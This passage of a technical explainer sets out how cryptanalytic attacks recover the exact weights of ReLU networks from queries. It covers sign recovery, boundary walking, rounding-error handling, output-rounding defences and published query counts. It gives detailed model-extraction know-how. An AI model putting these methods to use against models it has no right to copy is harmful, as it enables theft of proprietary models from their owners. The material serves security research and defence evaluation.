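Random critical points often leave some entries missing even after many merges. The attacker then searches for critical points of a particular neuron where the missing entries become visible, by walking along that neuron's bent boundary. The walk switches earlier neurons on as it crosses their boundaries.

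At (0.2, 2.1) in the example, the second neuron in the first layer is inactive, so its weight is missing from the row. That neuron is active past the bend at (1.4, 1.2), and solving the linear system at (1.4, 0.5) gives the complete row.

Like Rolnick and Körding, Carlini and colleagues steer the walk towards an earlier neuron that has not switched yet. They try 1,000 random directions along the boundary and take the one that brings this neuron closest to switching, which requires no queries. They report that steering this way needs several orders of magnitude fewer queries than walking in random directions.

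*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) found that some neurons have complete rows after a few rounds of merging, while others need more rounds. The original procedure keeps collecting points for the completed neurons and compares them all again in every round. The revised version discards these points, along with points from the targeted search that only repeat a known partial signature.

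### Peeling off a layer

Once the attacker has the rows, biases and neuron signs of layer j, the attacker can compute that layer's outputs for any input without a query. These outputs replace those of layer j − 1 in the next round. The attacker extends M by the factor DⱼAⱼ and starts on layer j + 1.

The order of the recovered rows and any positive scale factors don't matter, because the weights recovered for the next layer adjust to them.

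A negative factor can't be absorbed in this way. Suppose the attacker recovers the example's first neuron as −3x₁ − 4x₂ + 5. At (2, 1) the true neuron outputs 5, but the attacker's version computes −5 before the ReLU and outputs 0. The linear system for the next layer would then have the wrong coefficients. So the attacker has to determine the sign of every neuron in a layer before recovering the next one, and the measurements described so far don't reveal those signs.

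### The output layer

After the last hidden layer, only a weighted sum and a bias remain. With a single output, and g₁, …, gₙ as the outputs of the last hidden layer, the network is

f(x) = a₁g₁(x) + … + aₙgₙ(x) + b.

The attacker can compute every gᵢ(x), so each query gives one linear equation for the n + 1 unknowns. Carlini and colleagues solve these equations by least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error. No ReLU follows this layer, so the solution gives the weights their correct signs. *Navigating the Deep* notes that this step needs no new queries, because the attacker can reuse points from earlier stages.

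In the example, the recovered neuron is g = ReLU(0.2h₁ + 0.4h₂ − 0.8), and the network has the form f = a·g + b. At (0, 0), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, so g = 0. The network returns 1, which gives b = 1. At (2, 1), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 1, so g = 0.6. The network returns 16, which gives a = 15/0.6 = 25. The true outgoing weight is 5, and the extra factor of 5 makes up for the recovered row being a fifth of the true one. The copy,

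25·ReLU(0.2h₁ + 0.4h₂ − 0.8) + 1,

therefore gives the same output as the target on every input.

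## What do critical points leave undetermined?

Measurements at a critical point give a neuron's weights and bias only up to a common factor. The size of this factor doesn't matter, but the attacker needs its sign before moving on to the next layer.

### Order and scale

The row's size does not need to be determined because ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for every positive c, so adjusting the outgoing weight compensates for any positive rescaling of the row and bias. In the running example, the row (3, 4) with bias −5 and outgoing weight 2 contributes the same amount at every input as the row (1, 4/3) with bias −5/3 and outgoing weight 6.

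Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that the same is true of merging two neurons with identical weights and biases, and of removing a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

Each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's outputs, which reduces by one the number of values that queries can determine. The example has nine parameters and two hidden neurons, so queries can determine at most seven values. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* proves that this maximum, the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, is attainable in every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. Each of these architectures also has a set of weights, with positive probability, that the outputs determine completely except for the order and scale of the hidden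 neurons. This extends the theorem by Grigsby and colleagues to hidden layers narrower than the input.

Carlini and colleagues matched and rescaled the rows of a copy's weight matrices before comparing them with the target's. For some networks this matching failed, even though the copy's outputs differed from the target's by at most 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but one input in a billion. They suspected that changes other than reordering and rescaling the rows could also leave the function unchanged.

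### A neuron and its mirror image

For any number n,

ReLU(n) − ReLU(−n) = n,

because one of the two terms is always zero. Applied to the first neuron of the example, this gives

2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) = 2·ReLU(−3x₁ − 4x₂ + 5) + 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10.

The neuron and its mirror image have the same crease and the same change in slope across it. They differ only by a linear term, which has no crease.

The attacker can't tell the two apart from measurements at the crease alone, because the rest of the network could supply that linear term. At (1, 1), on the second neuron's boundary, the gradient changes from (6, 8) to (9, 2). If the second neuron is active on the right, it contributes (3, −6) there, and everything else contributes (6, 8) on both sides. If it is active on the left, it contributes (−3, 6) there, and everything else contributes (9, 2) on both sides. Both explanations fit every query near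 the point, so the attacker has to find out what the other neurons contribute.

Sometimes even that doesn't settle the signs, because several flips cancel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair of networks:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6,

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

The two networks compute the same function, even though all three neurons have opposite signs. The rows (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel except for a constant, which the output bias absorbs. The example meets Grigsby and colleagues' geometric conditions for unique weights, so those conditions are not sufficient. Ramakrishnan also proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, the mirror identity is the only way to change the weights without changing the function, beyond obvious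 changes such as reordering, rescaling and merging neurons. The identity requires an exact cancellation, which has probability zero for weights drawn from a continuous distribution.

The sign also doesn't matter for a neuron that is active at every input. Its ReLU never changes its value, so the copy can leave the ReLU out, and then a negative factor does no more harm than a positive one. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) treats such neurons this way and lets the next layer absorb their signs and biases.

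### Moving one neuron at a time

The simplest way to find a sign is to change one neuron's sum while holding the others in its layer fixed. In the example, a step in the direction (2, 1) changes the first neuron's sum but leaves x₁ − 2x₂ unchanged. At (3, −1), on the first neuron's boundary, the output is 19. Adding 0.1 × (2, 1) to this point raises the output to 21, while subtracting it leaves the output at 19. The neuron is therefore active in the forward direction, where 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive, so the row (3, 4) has the right sign.

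Such a step exists for every first-layer neuron if the layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs and the rows of its weight matrix are linearly independent. A step is harder to find in deeper layers because the earlier layers can't output negative numbers. Carlini and colleagues note that the widths must never increase from layer to layer, and that the method can fail even then. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who call the method Freeze, estimate that each layer has to be about half as wide as the one before, since about half the neurons are inactive at any input. The attacker can check without any queries whether a suitable step exists.

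Canales-Martínez and colleagues also found a cheaper version that determines all the signs in a layer together. Around any input, the gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's rows in which every inactive neuron has coefficient zero. At (0, 0) in the example, three queries give the gradient (3, −6). With the recovered rows (1, 4/3) and (1, −2), the equation is

(3, −6) = c₁·(1, 4/3) + c₂·(1, −2),

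and the solution is c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 3. The first neuron is therefore inactive at (0, 0). Its recovered sum there is −5/3, which is negative as it should be, so its sign is right. If the attacker had recovered the negative of this row and bias, the sum would be 5/3 and the contradiction would reveal the error.

This system-of-equations method needs one more query than the layer has neurons. It found the 128 signs of a 784-128-1 network in about seven seconds. Like Freeze, it requires enough independent directions in which to move the layer's inputs.

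### Using the next layer's bends

If a layer has more neurons than inputs, there is generally no way to change one neuron's weighted sum without changing another's. With three neurons and two inputs, for example, holding two of the sums fixed generally fixes both inputs, so the third sum can't change. Rolnick and Körding instead get the signs from the bends in a next-layer neuron's boundary.

Let vᵢ be the recovered row of neuron i and tᵢvᵢ the true one, where tᵢ is 1 or −1. On one piece of the next-layer boundary, let σᵢ be 1 if the recovered sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The neuron is active there if tᵢ and σᵢ agree. Its contribution to the next-layer neuron's gradient is therefore

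Wᵢ · (1 + tᵢσᵢ)/2 · tᵢvᵢ = Wᵢ · (tᵢ + σᵢ)/2 · vᵢ,

because tᵢ² = 1. The bends give the connecting weight Wᵢ whatever the value of tᵢ, so the unknown signs appear in a linear equation.

Take the next-layer neuron with the sum h₁ + 2h₂ − 4, and suppose the attacker has the second first-layer row backwards, as (−1, 2) with bias −1. On the vertical piece of the boundary, the gradient is (5, 0) and the recovered sums are positive for the first neuron and negative for the second. The equation is

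(5, 0) = (t₁ + 1)/2 · (3, 4) + (t₂ − 1) · (−1, 2),

which gives t₁ = 1 and t₂ = −1, so the second row needs flipping. The next-layer neuron's own sign is one more unknown, and equations from another piece determine it.

One next-layer neuron gives at most as many independent equations for the first-layer signs as there are inputs. Rolnick and Körding call the system overconstrained because every piece gives one equation per input coordinate, but a first-layer row is the same everywhere, so each unknown tᵢ has the same coefficients on every piece. If the first layer has more neurons than there are inputs, the attacker has to combine equations from several next-layer neurons, although the published proof uses only one.

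The 2020 attack can't simply borrow this method, because it computes next-layer weights from the current layer's outputs and so needs the signs first.

### Trying every sign pattern

For an expanding layer with d neurons, Carlini and colleagues try all 2ᵈ sign patterns. Checking each pattern by running the next layer's extraction would take an exponential number of queries, so they identify the right one with a test that needs no queries.

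The attacker collects many critical points of a single next-layer neuron. That neuron's sum is zero at each point, so the current layer's outputs h satisfy w·h + b = 0, where w and b are the neuron's weights and bias. For each sign pattern, the attacker computes h at every point and checks whether one nonzero w and one b satisfy the equation at all of them. The right pattern always passes, and a wrong one almost certainly fails if the points are varied enough.

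The table shows the test for the same next-layer neuron, with one critical point from each piece of its boundary. The first-layer sums at these points are (4, −3), (2, 1) and (−2, 2). The layer has two neurons, so the three output pairs must lie on one line to meet the condition.

| Signs tried | Outputs at (0.2, 2.1) | At (1.4, 0.7) | At (1, 0) | On one line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | yes |
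| −, + | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | no |
| +, − | (4, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| −, − | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | no |

If all three points came from the vertical piece, both sums would be positive at every point and all four patterns would pass. For example, the pattern −, − would make every output pair (0, 0). Carlini and colleagues therefore require a fully diverse set, in which every neuron of the current layer is active at some point in the set and inactive at another.

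The attacker doesn't need these critical points for the last hidden layer, because they can check each pattern by solving for the output weights and seeing whether those weights reproduce known outputs.

The number of queries grows only in proportion to the layer's width, but each additional neuron doubles the computation. A computer that tests a billion patterns a second would take about a millisecond for a 20-neuron layer and about 585 years for a 64-neuron layer. Recovering the 10-20-20-1 network was therefore feasible. Recovering the 784-128-1 network was feasible only because its hidden layer is narrower than its input, which lets the attacker change one neuron's value at a time.

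### Collecting the points along a boundary

Random line searches return critical points from many neurons, but the test requires a varied set of points from the same neuron. To collect these, Carlini and colleagues start at one critical point and follow its neuron's boundary from bend to bend, much as Rolnick and Körding do.

They first check that the point belongs to the next layer by testing whether the boundary stays flat up to the distance predicted from the recovered layers and bends there.

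Rounding causes a small error in the measured normal, which tilts the direction of travel, so a long step drifts off the boundary. To correct this, the attacker takes a shorter step, searches a small distance to either side for the boundary, and uses the corrected point to aim the rest of the way to the bend.

At the bend, the attacker has to find where the boundary continues. In exact arithmetic, searching just past the earlier neuron's boundary would be enough. But two points very close together give a poor estimate of a direction, because any error in their positions is large compared with the distance between them. Carlini and colleagues therefore draw a small square around the bend, in a plane through it, and search its sides for creases. They should find four, two from the earlier neuron's boundary and two from the boundary they are following. They keep doubling the square until a fifth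 crease shows that another neuron's boundary has entered, then use the largest square with only four.

In the example, the next-layer boundary bends at (1.4, 1.2). If the rest of the network keeps all these creases visible and adds none nearby, squares centred there and reaching 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 to each side all have four crossings. At 0.8, the square also cuts the first neuron's line, 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, which adds two more. The attacker therefore goes back to 0.4, where the crossings are (1, 1), (1.8, 1.4), (1, 1.5) and (1.4, 0.8). The first two lie on the second neuron's line, x₁ − 2x₂ = −1, and the third is on the piece the attacker came from. The walk continues from (1.4, 0.8), where the second neuron is active for the first time.

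With more than two inputs, the attacker chooses a direction along the new piece using the same steering method that fills gaps in partial signatures, but steers towards a neuron not yet seen both active and inactive.

### What replaced exhaustive search

In a 2024 Eurocrypt paper, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with a polynomial-time vote called the neuron wiggle. At a critical point, the attacker steps both ways along a direction that changes the target neuron's sum as much as possible compared with the other neurons' sums. The output usually changes more on the side where the target neuron is active. At (3, −1) in the example, a small step along (3, 4) changes the output by 0.35 forward and 0.15 back, which correctly identifies the forward side as active. If the second neuron's outgoing weight were 9 instead of 3, the changes would be 0.05 and 0.45, and this point's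 vote would be wrong. The attacker therefore takes a majority vote over about 200 critical points. This does not help in the last hidden layer, where the outgoing weights are the same at every point, so the attacker solves a separate linear system there.

They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, where exhaustive search would have to cover 2²⁵⁶ sign patterns per layer. Finding the signs took about 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, but they assumed that the signatures were already known. They expected more critical points to correct the few doubtful votes. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* found that adding points often doesn't correct them, and went back to exhaustive search for the doubtful neurons.

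*Navigating the Deep* removes that last exponential step by combining the vote with the system of equations. In an expanding layer, the system has too many unknowns, but every inactive neuron has coefficient zero. The attacker therefore deletes the unknowns of the neurons that the vote most confidently marks as inactive until the system has a unique solution, which gives the doubtful signs. The attacker can also add equations from neighbouring regions in which the current and later layers keep the same active neurons. In a 784-input network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the vote alone found 44 of the 56 signs after the first layer, and the combination found all 56. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the combination reduced wrong signs from 15 to zero. Both comparisons assumed that the earlier layers were known, but the method is also part of a complete attack that reaches eight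 hidden layers.

A similar combination works even when the attacker sees only class labels. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take their vote from how the border between two classes bends at a neuron's crease. Given the signatures and earlier layers, they recovered all 512 signs of a network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, where the previous voting method would have left 2⁵² sign patterns to try. They computed the border directions for that network from its true weights, but on a smaller MNIST network they measured them with label queries and recovered all 320 signs.

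## How does the attack cope with rounding error?

The attack as described so far assumes exact arithmetic. Real outputs contain rounding errors, which can be larger than the small output differences the attack relies on. Carlini and colleagues therefore revised several steps to make the attack work in practice.

### Why short steps lose digits

A step has to be short to stay next to a single boundary, but a short step changes the output only slightly. Subtracting two nearly equal outputs cancels their leading digits and leaves the last few, which rounding has affected most.

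Near (2, 1) in the running example, the output is 14 and the slope along x₁ is 9. In 64-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 1.8·10⁻¹⁵ apart, so the difference between two outputs can be off by about that much. A step of 0.001 changes the output by 0.009, which gives the slope to about twelve digits, while a step of 10⁻⁹ gives about six. With a step of 10⁻¹⁵, evaluating the formula from left to right gives a slope of 10.7 instead of 9.

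Short steps also magnify any error in the position of the critical point. Suppose the attacker's point is slightly off, so that the neuron's sum there is v instead of zero. For a step s along input i, the second difference is then

c·(|wᵢ| − |v|/s)

instead of c·|wᵢ|, as long as the step still crosses the boundary. Every entry loses the same amount, which distorts the ratios between them. The second neuron of the example has weights 1 and −2. If v is 10⁻⁹ and s is 10⁻⁶, the attacker measures a ratio of 1.999/0.999, or about 2.001, instead of 2. With s = 0.001, the error in the ratio is only about 10⁻⁶.

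The attacker wants the longest step that crosses no other boundary. The idealised version of the 2020 attack measures slopes at a point on each side of the boundary, using steps much shorter than the distance from that point to the boundary. In practice, Carlini and colleagues move and measure along the same direction. This needs only one step size and allows steps that are orders of magnitude longer, but they then need extra steps in combined directions to find the relative signs.

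Even so, they recover the first layer's weights to only about 20 bits, an error of roughly 10⁻⁶.

### Merging measurements that almost agree

Two measurements of the same neuron, once put on the same scale, would be identical in exact arithmetic. Rounding error makes them differ slightly, so the attacker needs a rule for deciding whether two measurements match.

Carlini and colleagues build a graph of the measured vectors, linking two vectors if more than log d₀ of their entries differ by less than 10⁻⁵, where d₀ is the number of network inputs. With base-2 logarithms, a network with 784 inputs requires at least ten matching entries, which was too few against TraintoDefend. They treat all vectors connected directly or through other vectors as measurements of one neuron, so a single false link merges two neurons.

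Each group then contains several noisy versions of one row, which the attacker must combine. Dividing each version by its first entry is inaccurate if that entry is small. Suppose the true row is (0.001, 2, −3) and every measured entry is off by up to 10⁻⁶. An error of 10⁻⁶ is 0.1% of the first entry, so dividing by that entry can give all the others an error of about 0.1%. Dividing by the third entry keeps all the errors below 10⁻⁶.

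Carlini and colleagues therefore compute the ratio between every pair of entries in every vector of the group. For each pair, they take the median ratio as their estimate and the standard deviation as a measure of its error. The median limits the effect of a bad measurement. For example, if three vectors give ratios of −2.00001, −1.99999 and −1.7, the median is −1.99999 but the mean is −1.9.

They then look for more accurate indirect estimates of the ratios. The ratio of entry a to entry b equals the ratio of a to x times the ratio of x to b, for any third entry x. If the errors of these two ratios add up to less than the error of the direct estimate, their product replaces it. Indirect estimates also supply ratios that no single vector contains, as in the earlier merging of two partial signatures.

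When no replacement improves the estimates further, the attack normalises the row by the entry whose ratios have the smallest total error.

### How errors grow between layers

A small error in the first layer matters mainly because the attacker uses the recovered layer to compute the inputs to the second. According to Carlini and colleagues, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second. This can make the third layer impossible to recover, because its computed inputs differ too much from the true ones.

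Solving a linear system can magnify errors this much when two earlier neurons have similar rows. Suppose two active first-layer neurons have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and a second-layer neuron has weights 1 and 2 on them. Steps along the two inputs give the equations

w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₁ + 1.01w₂ = 3.02.

If the attacker recovers 1.0101 instead of 1.01, the solution changes from (1, 2) to about (1.02, 1.98). An error of 0.0001 in one first-layer weight causes errors of about 0.02 in the second layer, roughly two hundred times as large.

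Merging suffers too. Errors of 10⁻⁴ exceed the tolerance of 10⁻⁵, so two measurements of the same neuron may no longer match.

### Refining the weights from positions

Carlini and colleagues stop this growth by refining each layer before they move on to the next. They assume that the earlier layers are already accurate, which holds trivially for the first layer, whose inputs the attacker chooses. For each neuron, the refinement has three steps:

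1. Using the recovered weights, compute points where the neuron's sum should be zero. This takes no queries. Because the weights are slightly wrong, the true sum at these points is small but not zero.
2. Search a short segment through each computed point, in a random direction, for the true critical point. This uses the same line search as before, including the two-line test.
3. Compute the previous layer's outputs h at each true critical point, and solve the equations w·h + b = 0 for the weights w and bias b.

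A row with n incoming weights has n + 1 unknowns including the bias, but its scale is arbitrary, so n independent equations are enough. *Navigating the Deep* therefore requires at least as many points as the previous layer has neurons. A weight appears in a point's equation only if the previous-layer neuron it multiplies is active at that point, so in deeper layers the points must come from several linear regions.

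Suppose the attacker has measured the signature of the example's first neuron as (1, 1.334) instead of (1, 4/3), and has computed the bias as −1.66733 from the critical point (1/3, 1). The recovered row predicts critical points at about (1.66733, 0) and (−1.00067, 2). Searching along x₁ around each, the attacker finds the creases at (5/3, 0) and (−1, 2). With the first weight set to 1, the equations are

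5/3 + b = 0 and −1 + 2w₂ + b = 0,

which give b = −5/3 and w₂ = 4/3.

Positions give better weights than slopes because the attacker no longer divides by a tiny step. The two-line test finds a crease where two straight lines meet. If one line's slope is off by δ, the position is off by about

δ · (distance from the crease to that end of the interval) / (change in slope).

On a segment 0.002 long, with δ = 10⁻⁹ and a change in slope of 6, this error in position is less than 4·10⁻¹³. The attack then computes the row from points that can lie far apart. The two above are more than 3 units apart, so the small errors in their positions barely affect the direction of the line through them.

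The search in step 2 sometimes finds another neuron's crease. Suppose a third search in the example returns (0.602, 0.801), which is on the second neuron's line. Fitting all three points by least squares gives a weight of about 1.33355, while the two correct points alone give exactly 4/3. This error of about 0.0002 is far too large for a procedure meant to reach ten or more correct digits.

Carlini and colleagues reduce the number of these outliers by shortening the segments. A shorter segment is less likely to hit the right crease, but the chance of hitting a wrong one falls faster. They choose a length at which about half the searches fail. They then replace ordinary least squares with an outlier-tolerant regression method from research on poisoned training data. If this still doesn't improve the row, they keep the original. They leave open how to get high precision efficiently when only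 slightly more than half of the points are correct.

The refinement reduces the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ (3·10⁻⁵) to 2⁻³⁵ (3·10⁻¹¹) or less. Carlini and colleagues describe it as doubling the number of correct bits, up to the limit of the arithmetic's precision.

### What later attacks changed

Refinement can be slow. In the experiments of *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, it took 33 times as long as recovering the signatures and 17 times as long as recovering the signs, according to *Navigating the Deep*. Much of the difficulty was in finding enough critical points for each neuron. *Beyond Slow Signs* recommended skipping refinement, but acknowledged that precision remained a concern for a complete attack. *Navigating the Deep* instead collects a large pool of critical points at the start, uses them to sort neurons into layers, and reuses them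 for refinement, which then takes a small part of the total time.

Refinement also cannot improve the measurements used to recover the layer itself, because it can start only once the rows are complete. *Navigating the Deep* found two more sources of error and a remedy for each.

One is the arbitrary scale of the recovered neurons. In the system 7w₁ − w₂ = 1 and 2w₁ + 4w₂ = 2 from the deeper-layer example, suppose the attacker had recovered the first neuron at a thousandth of its size. The equations would become

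0.007w₁ − w₂ = 1 and 0.002w₁ + 4w₂ = 2.

The first column is now hundreds of times smaller than the second, and such an imbalance can make the solution very sensitive to small errors. To reduce this sensitivity, the attack rescales each column so that its entries lie between −1 and 1, solves the system, and then undoes the scaling. For example, setting u₁ = 0.007w₁ and u₂ = 4w₂ gives the equations u₁ − u₂/4 = 1 and (2/7)u₁ + u₂ = 2. In the third layer of a 784-input network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, rescaling made the partial signatures about ten times as precise. The share of critical points that the attack could merge rose from 88.9% to 96.2%.

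The other source of error is critical points where the slope barely changes. The formula for the position error divides by the change in slope, so these points are hard to locate precisely. *Navigating the Deep* therefore uses only points with larger slope changes for refinement. It reports a threefold gain in precision on the same network's first layer, but little effect in narrow layers, whose equations include few points with small slope changes.

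### If the owner rounds the outputs

If the attack depends on the last digits of the output, the model's owner could round them off. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested this defense on earlier attacks that solve equations for a model's parameters. Rounding the class probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened those attacks, but they still did far better than retraining a model on class labels alone.

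*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja) tests the 2020 attack on networks with rounded outputs. The network computes in 64-bit arithmetic, but the owner rounds each output to the nearest multiple of 2¹⁻ᴺ before returning it. With N = 64, the attack's original software extracted eight of nine small networks. With N = 32 or less, it extracted none, because it relies on output differences of about 10⁻¹¹, while the returned values are at least about 5·10⁻¹⁰ apart.

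At N = 32, rounding changes the outputs by about one part in 10¹⁰. This is about a million times larger than the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, although Noman and colleagues describe it as below that noise. The change is still too small to matter to most users, so the defence seems to have no drawback.

An attacker can reduce the effect of rounding by taking longer steps. If the network is linear from x − Rd to x + Rd, the rounded outputs at the two ends give the slope along d with an error of at most 2¹⁻ᴺ/(2R). Suppose the example's outputs are rounded to two decimal places. Around (2, 1), moving x₁ by 0.001 each way gives outputs of 14.01 and 13.99, and therefore a slope of 10. Moving it by 0.333 each way gives outputs of 17.00 and 11.00, and therefore a slope of 9.009, which is closer to the true slope of 9.

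Noman and colleagues lengthen the step until the two outputs are at least 64 rounding levels apart. They shorten it if the output at the midpoint shows that the step has crossed a crease. They then subtract gradients from neighbouring regions to get weight rows, as before. The table shows how many networks each attack extracted.

| N | Spacing of outputs | Original attack | Longer steps, 20-10-1 | Longer steps, 40-20-1 |
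|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5·10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 2·10⁻⁶ | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 8·10⁻⁶ | not tested | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 3·10⁻⁵ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 | 8·10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Coarser rounding requires longer steps, which eventually no longer fit inside a linear region. More queries do not help. On an 80-40-1 network, the attack used 12 million queries at N = 18 and 31 million at N = 16, but the copy's average error rose from 35% to 68% of the average output.

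Noman and colleagues conclude that an owner should round to 16 bits or fewer, which changes the outputs by about five parts in a million. That threshold is not dependable, because the attack still succeeded on one of the three 40-20-1 networks at 16 bits. In a single preliminary run on a 10-15-15-1 network, it worked even at 8 bits, with an average error of about 11%. However, Noman and colleagues counted any copy with an average error below 50% as a success, so these copies can be far less accurate than those of the 2020 attack.

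Random rounding would add noise to each measurement, but Noman and colleagues point out that the attacker could average the results of repeated queries. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* also notes that some attacks need only class labels, and concludes that limiting output precision does not generally prevent extraction.

### If the network itself uses fewer bits

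Rounding the stored weights protects them much less than rounding the outputs. *Beyond Slow Signs* lists high-precision weights among the 2020 attack's requirements, but Noman and colleagues found that the attack still worked almost perfectly on weights rounded to 16 bits and failed only at about 8 bits. A network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, so if it computes its outputs in 64-bit arithmetic, the attacker can measure its slopes as before.

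Running the whole computation at lower precision is a bigger obstacle. In the common 16-bit format, numbers just above 2 are 1/512 apart and numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart. Near (2, 1), the attacker could not submit an input with x₁ = 2.0005, and the output could change only in jumps of 1/128.

Abad and colleagues measured the effect of rounding error on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. In 32-bit arithmetic, they could use 98% of the boundary crossings in networks with random weights and 97% in trained ones, almost as many as in 64-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, these shares fell to 2.4% and 1.1%.

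They also improved the measurements by combining the noisy copies of the weight row that the different outputs provide. A singular value decomposition finds the direction that best fits all the copies and needs no extra queries. This helped most in 32-bit arithmetic. Longer steps can also help, but the attacker has to test whether a step stays within one region, and at low precision that test may accept steps that cross a boundary.

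*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) showed that extraction can work even in 16-bit arithmetic, though on a different kind of target. The attack extracted single blocks of a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with up to about a million parameters and randomly generated test weights. Because rounding would hide the effect of tiny steps, the attack fitted a wider ReLU network to the block's outputs, and finally adjusted all the recovered parts together.

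| Arithmetic | Largest relative output error |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.20·10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 5.49·10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 1.07·10⁻³ |
| 16-bit (BF16, with fewer significant digits) | 8.16·10⁻³ |

These errors are only about 2 to 20 times the rounding error of a single operation in each format, so the copies are nearly as accurate as the target's own arithmetic allows. Zheng and colleagues note that an attacker who computes at higher precision can't recover digits that the target never returned.

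## How many queries did the 2020 attack need, and how exact were the copies?

Carlini and colleagues extracted six networks, with between 66,000 and 3 million queries each, and reported a worst-case output error below 10⁻⁷ for every copy. They also ran earlier attacks on four of the networks. In the table, "earlier" means the attack by Jagielski and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer, and the attack by Rolnick and Körding for those with two.

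| Network | Weights | Attack | Queries | Queries per weight | Worst-case output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | earlier | 2^18.2, 300,000 | 12 | 2^4.5, 23 | 2^−1.7, 0.3 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2020 | 2^19.2, 600,000 | 24 | 2^−27.4, 6·10⁻⁹ | 2^−30.2, 8·10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | earlier | 2^20.2, 1.2 million | 12 | 2^5.1, 34 | 2^−1.8, 0.3 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2020 | 2^21.5, 3.0 million | 30 | 2^−24.7, 4·10⁻⁸ | 2^−29.4, 1·10⁻⁹ |
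| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | earlier | 2^22, 4.2 million | 20,000 | 2^−3.4, 0.09 | 2^−12, 2·10⁻⁴ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2020 | 2^16.0, 66,000 | 310 | 2^−38.0, 4·10⁻¹² | 2^−36, 1·10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | earlier | 2^25, 34 million | 54,000 | failed | failed |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 2020 | 2^17.1, 140,000 | 230 | 2^−38.7, 2·10⁻¹² | 2^−37, 7·10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2020 | 2^17.8, 230,000 | 210 | 2^−23.4, 9·10⁻⁸ | 2^−27.1, 7·10⁻⁹ |
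| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2020 | 2^18.5, 370,000 | 92 | 2^−40.4, 7·10⁻¹³ | 2^−39.7, 1·10⁻¹² |

The weight counts leave out biases. Carlini and colleagues print 420 for the 10-20-20-1 network, but 10·20 + 20·20 + 20 is 620.

### More queries on one hidden layer, fewer on two

On the networks with one hidden layer, the 2020 attack used 2 to 2.5 times as many queries as the earlier one, but its copies were much more precise. The largest weight error fell from about 0.3 to about 10⁻⁹. Jagielski and colleagues had reported an average weight error of 9·10⁻⁷ for an MNIST network, which is several hundred times the largest error in the new copies.

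The refinement step probably accounts for most of the extra queries. It needs about 784 correct critical points for each neuron, or one per incoming weight. A line search takes at least five queries, and about half of the searches fail by design, so each weight needs at least ten queries. Adding these to the earlier attack's 12 gives 22, close to the 24 in the table.

On networks with two hidden layers, the 2020 attack was more precise than Rolnick and Körding's method and needed far fewer queries. It used 64 times fewer on the 10-10-10-1 network and about 240 times fewer on the 10-20-20-1 network, where the older method used 34 million queries without producing a copy.

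The attack needed about ten times as many queries per weight for 10-10-10-1 as for 784-128-1. Depth is one possible reason. Another is that each hidden neuron in the small network has only ten incoming weights, so the queries used to find and check its critical points are divided among ten weights rather than 784. Per hidden neuron, the small network needed fewer queries, about 3,300 compared with 23,000.

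The best-known result is the extraction, in under an hour, of a 100,000-parameter MNIST network with a single hidden layer (784-128-1). The largest network with more than one hidden layer had 4,020 weights, and only one network had three hidden layers. In slides for a talk on the paper, Carlini and colleagues answered "Yes" to the question of whether queries can reveal the parameters. In a footnote, they limited that answer to small, fully connected ReLU networks that have a few layers and are not "pathologically worst-case", and gave the precision as up to 40 bits, where 56 might be possible.

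Query counts also don't measure the exponential computation the attack needs to find neuron signs in an expanding network such as 10-20-20-1.

### The claimed savings

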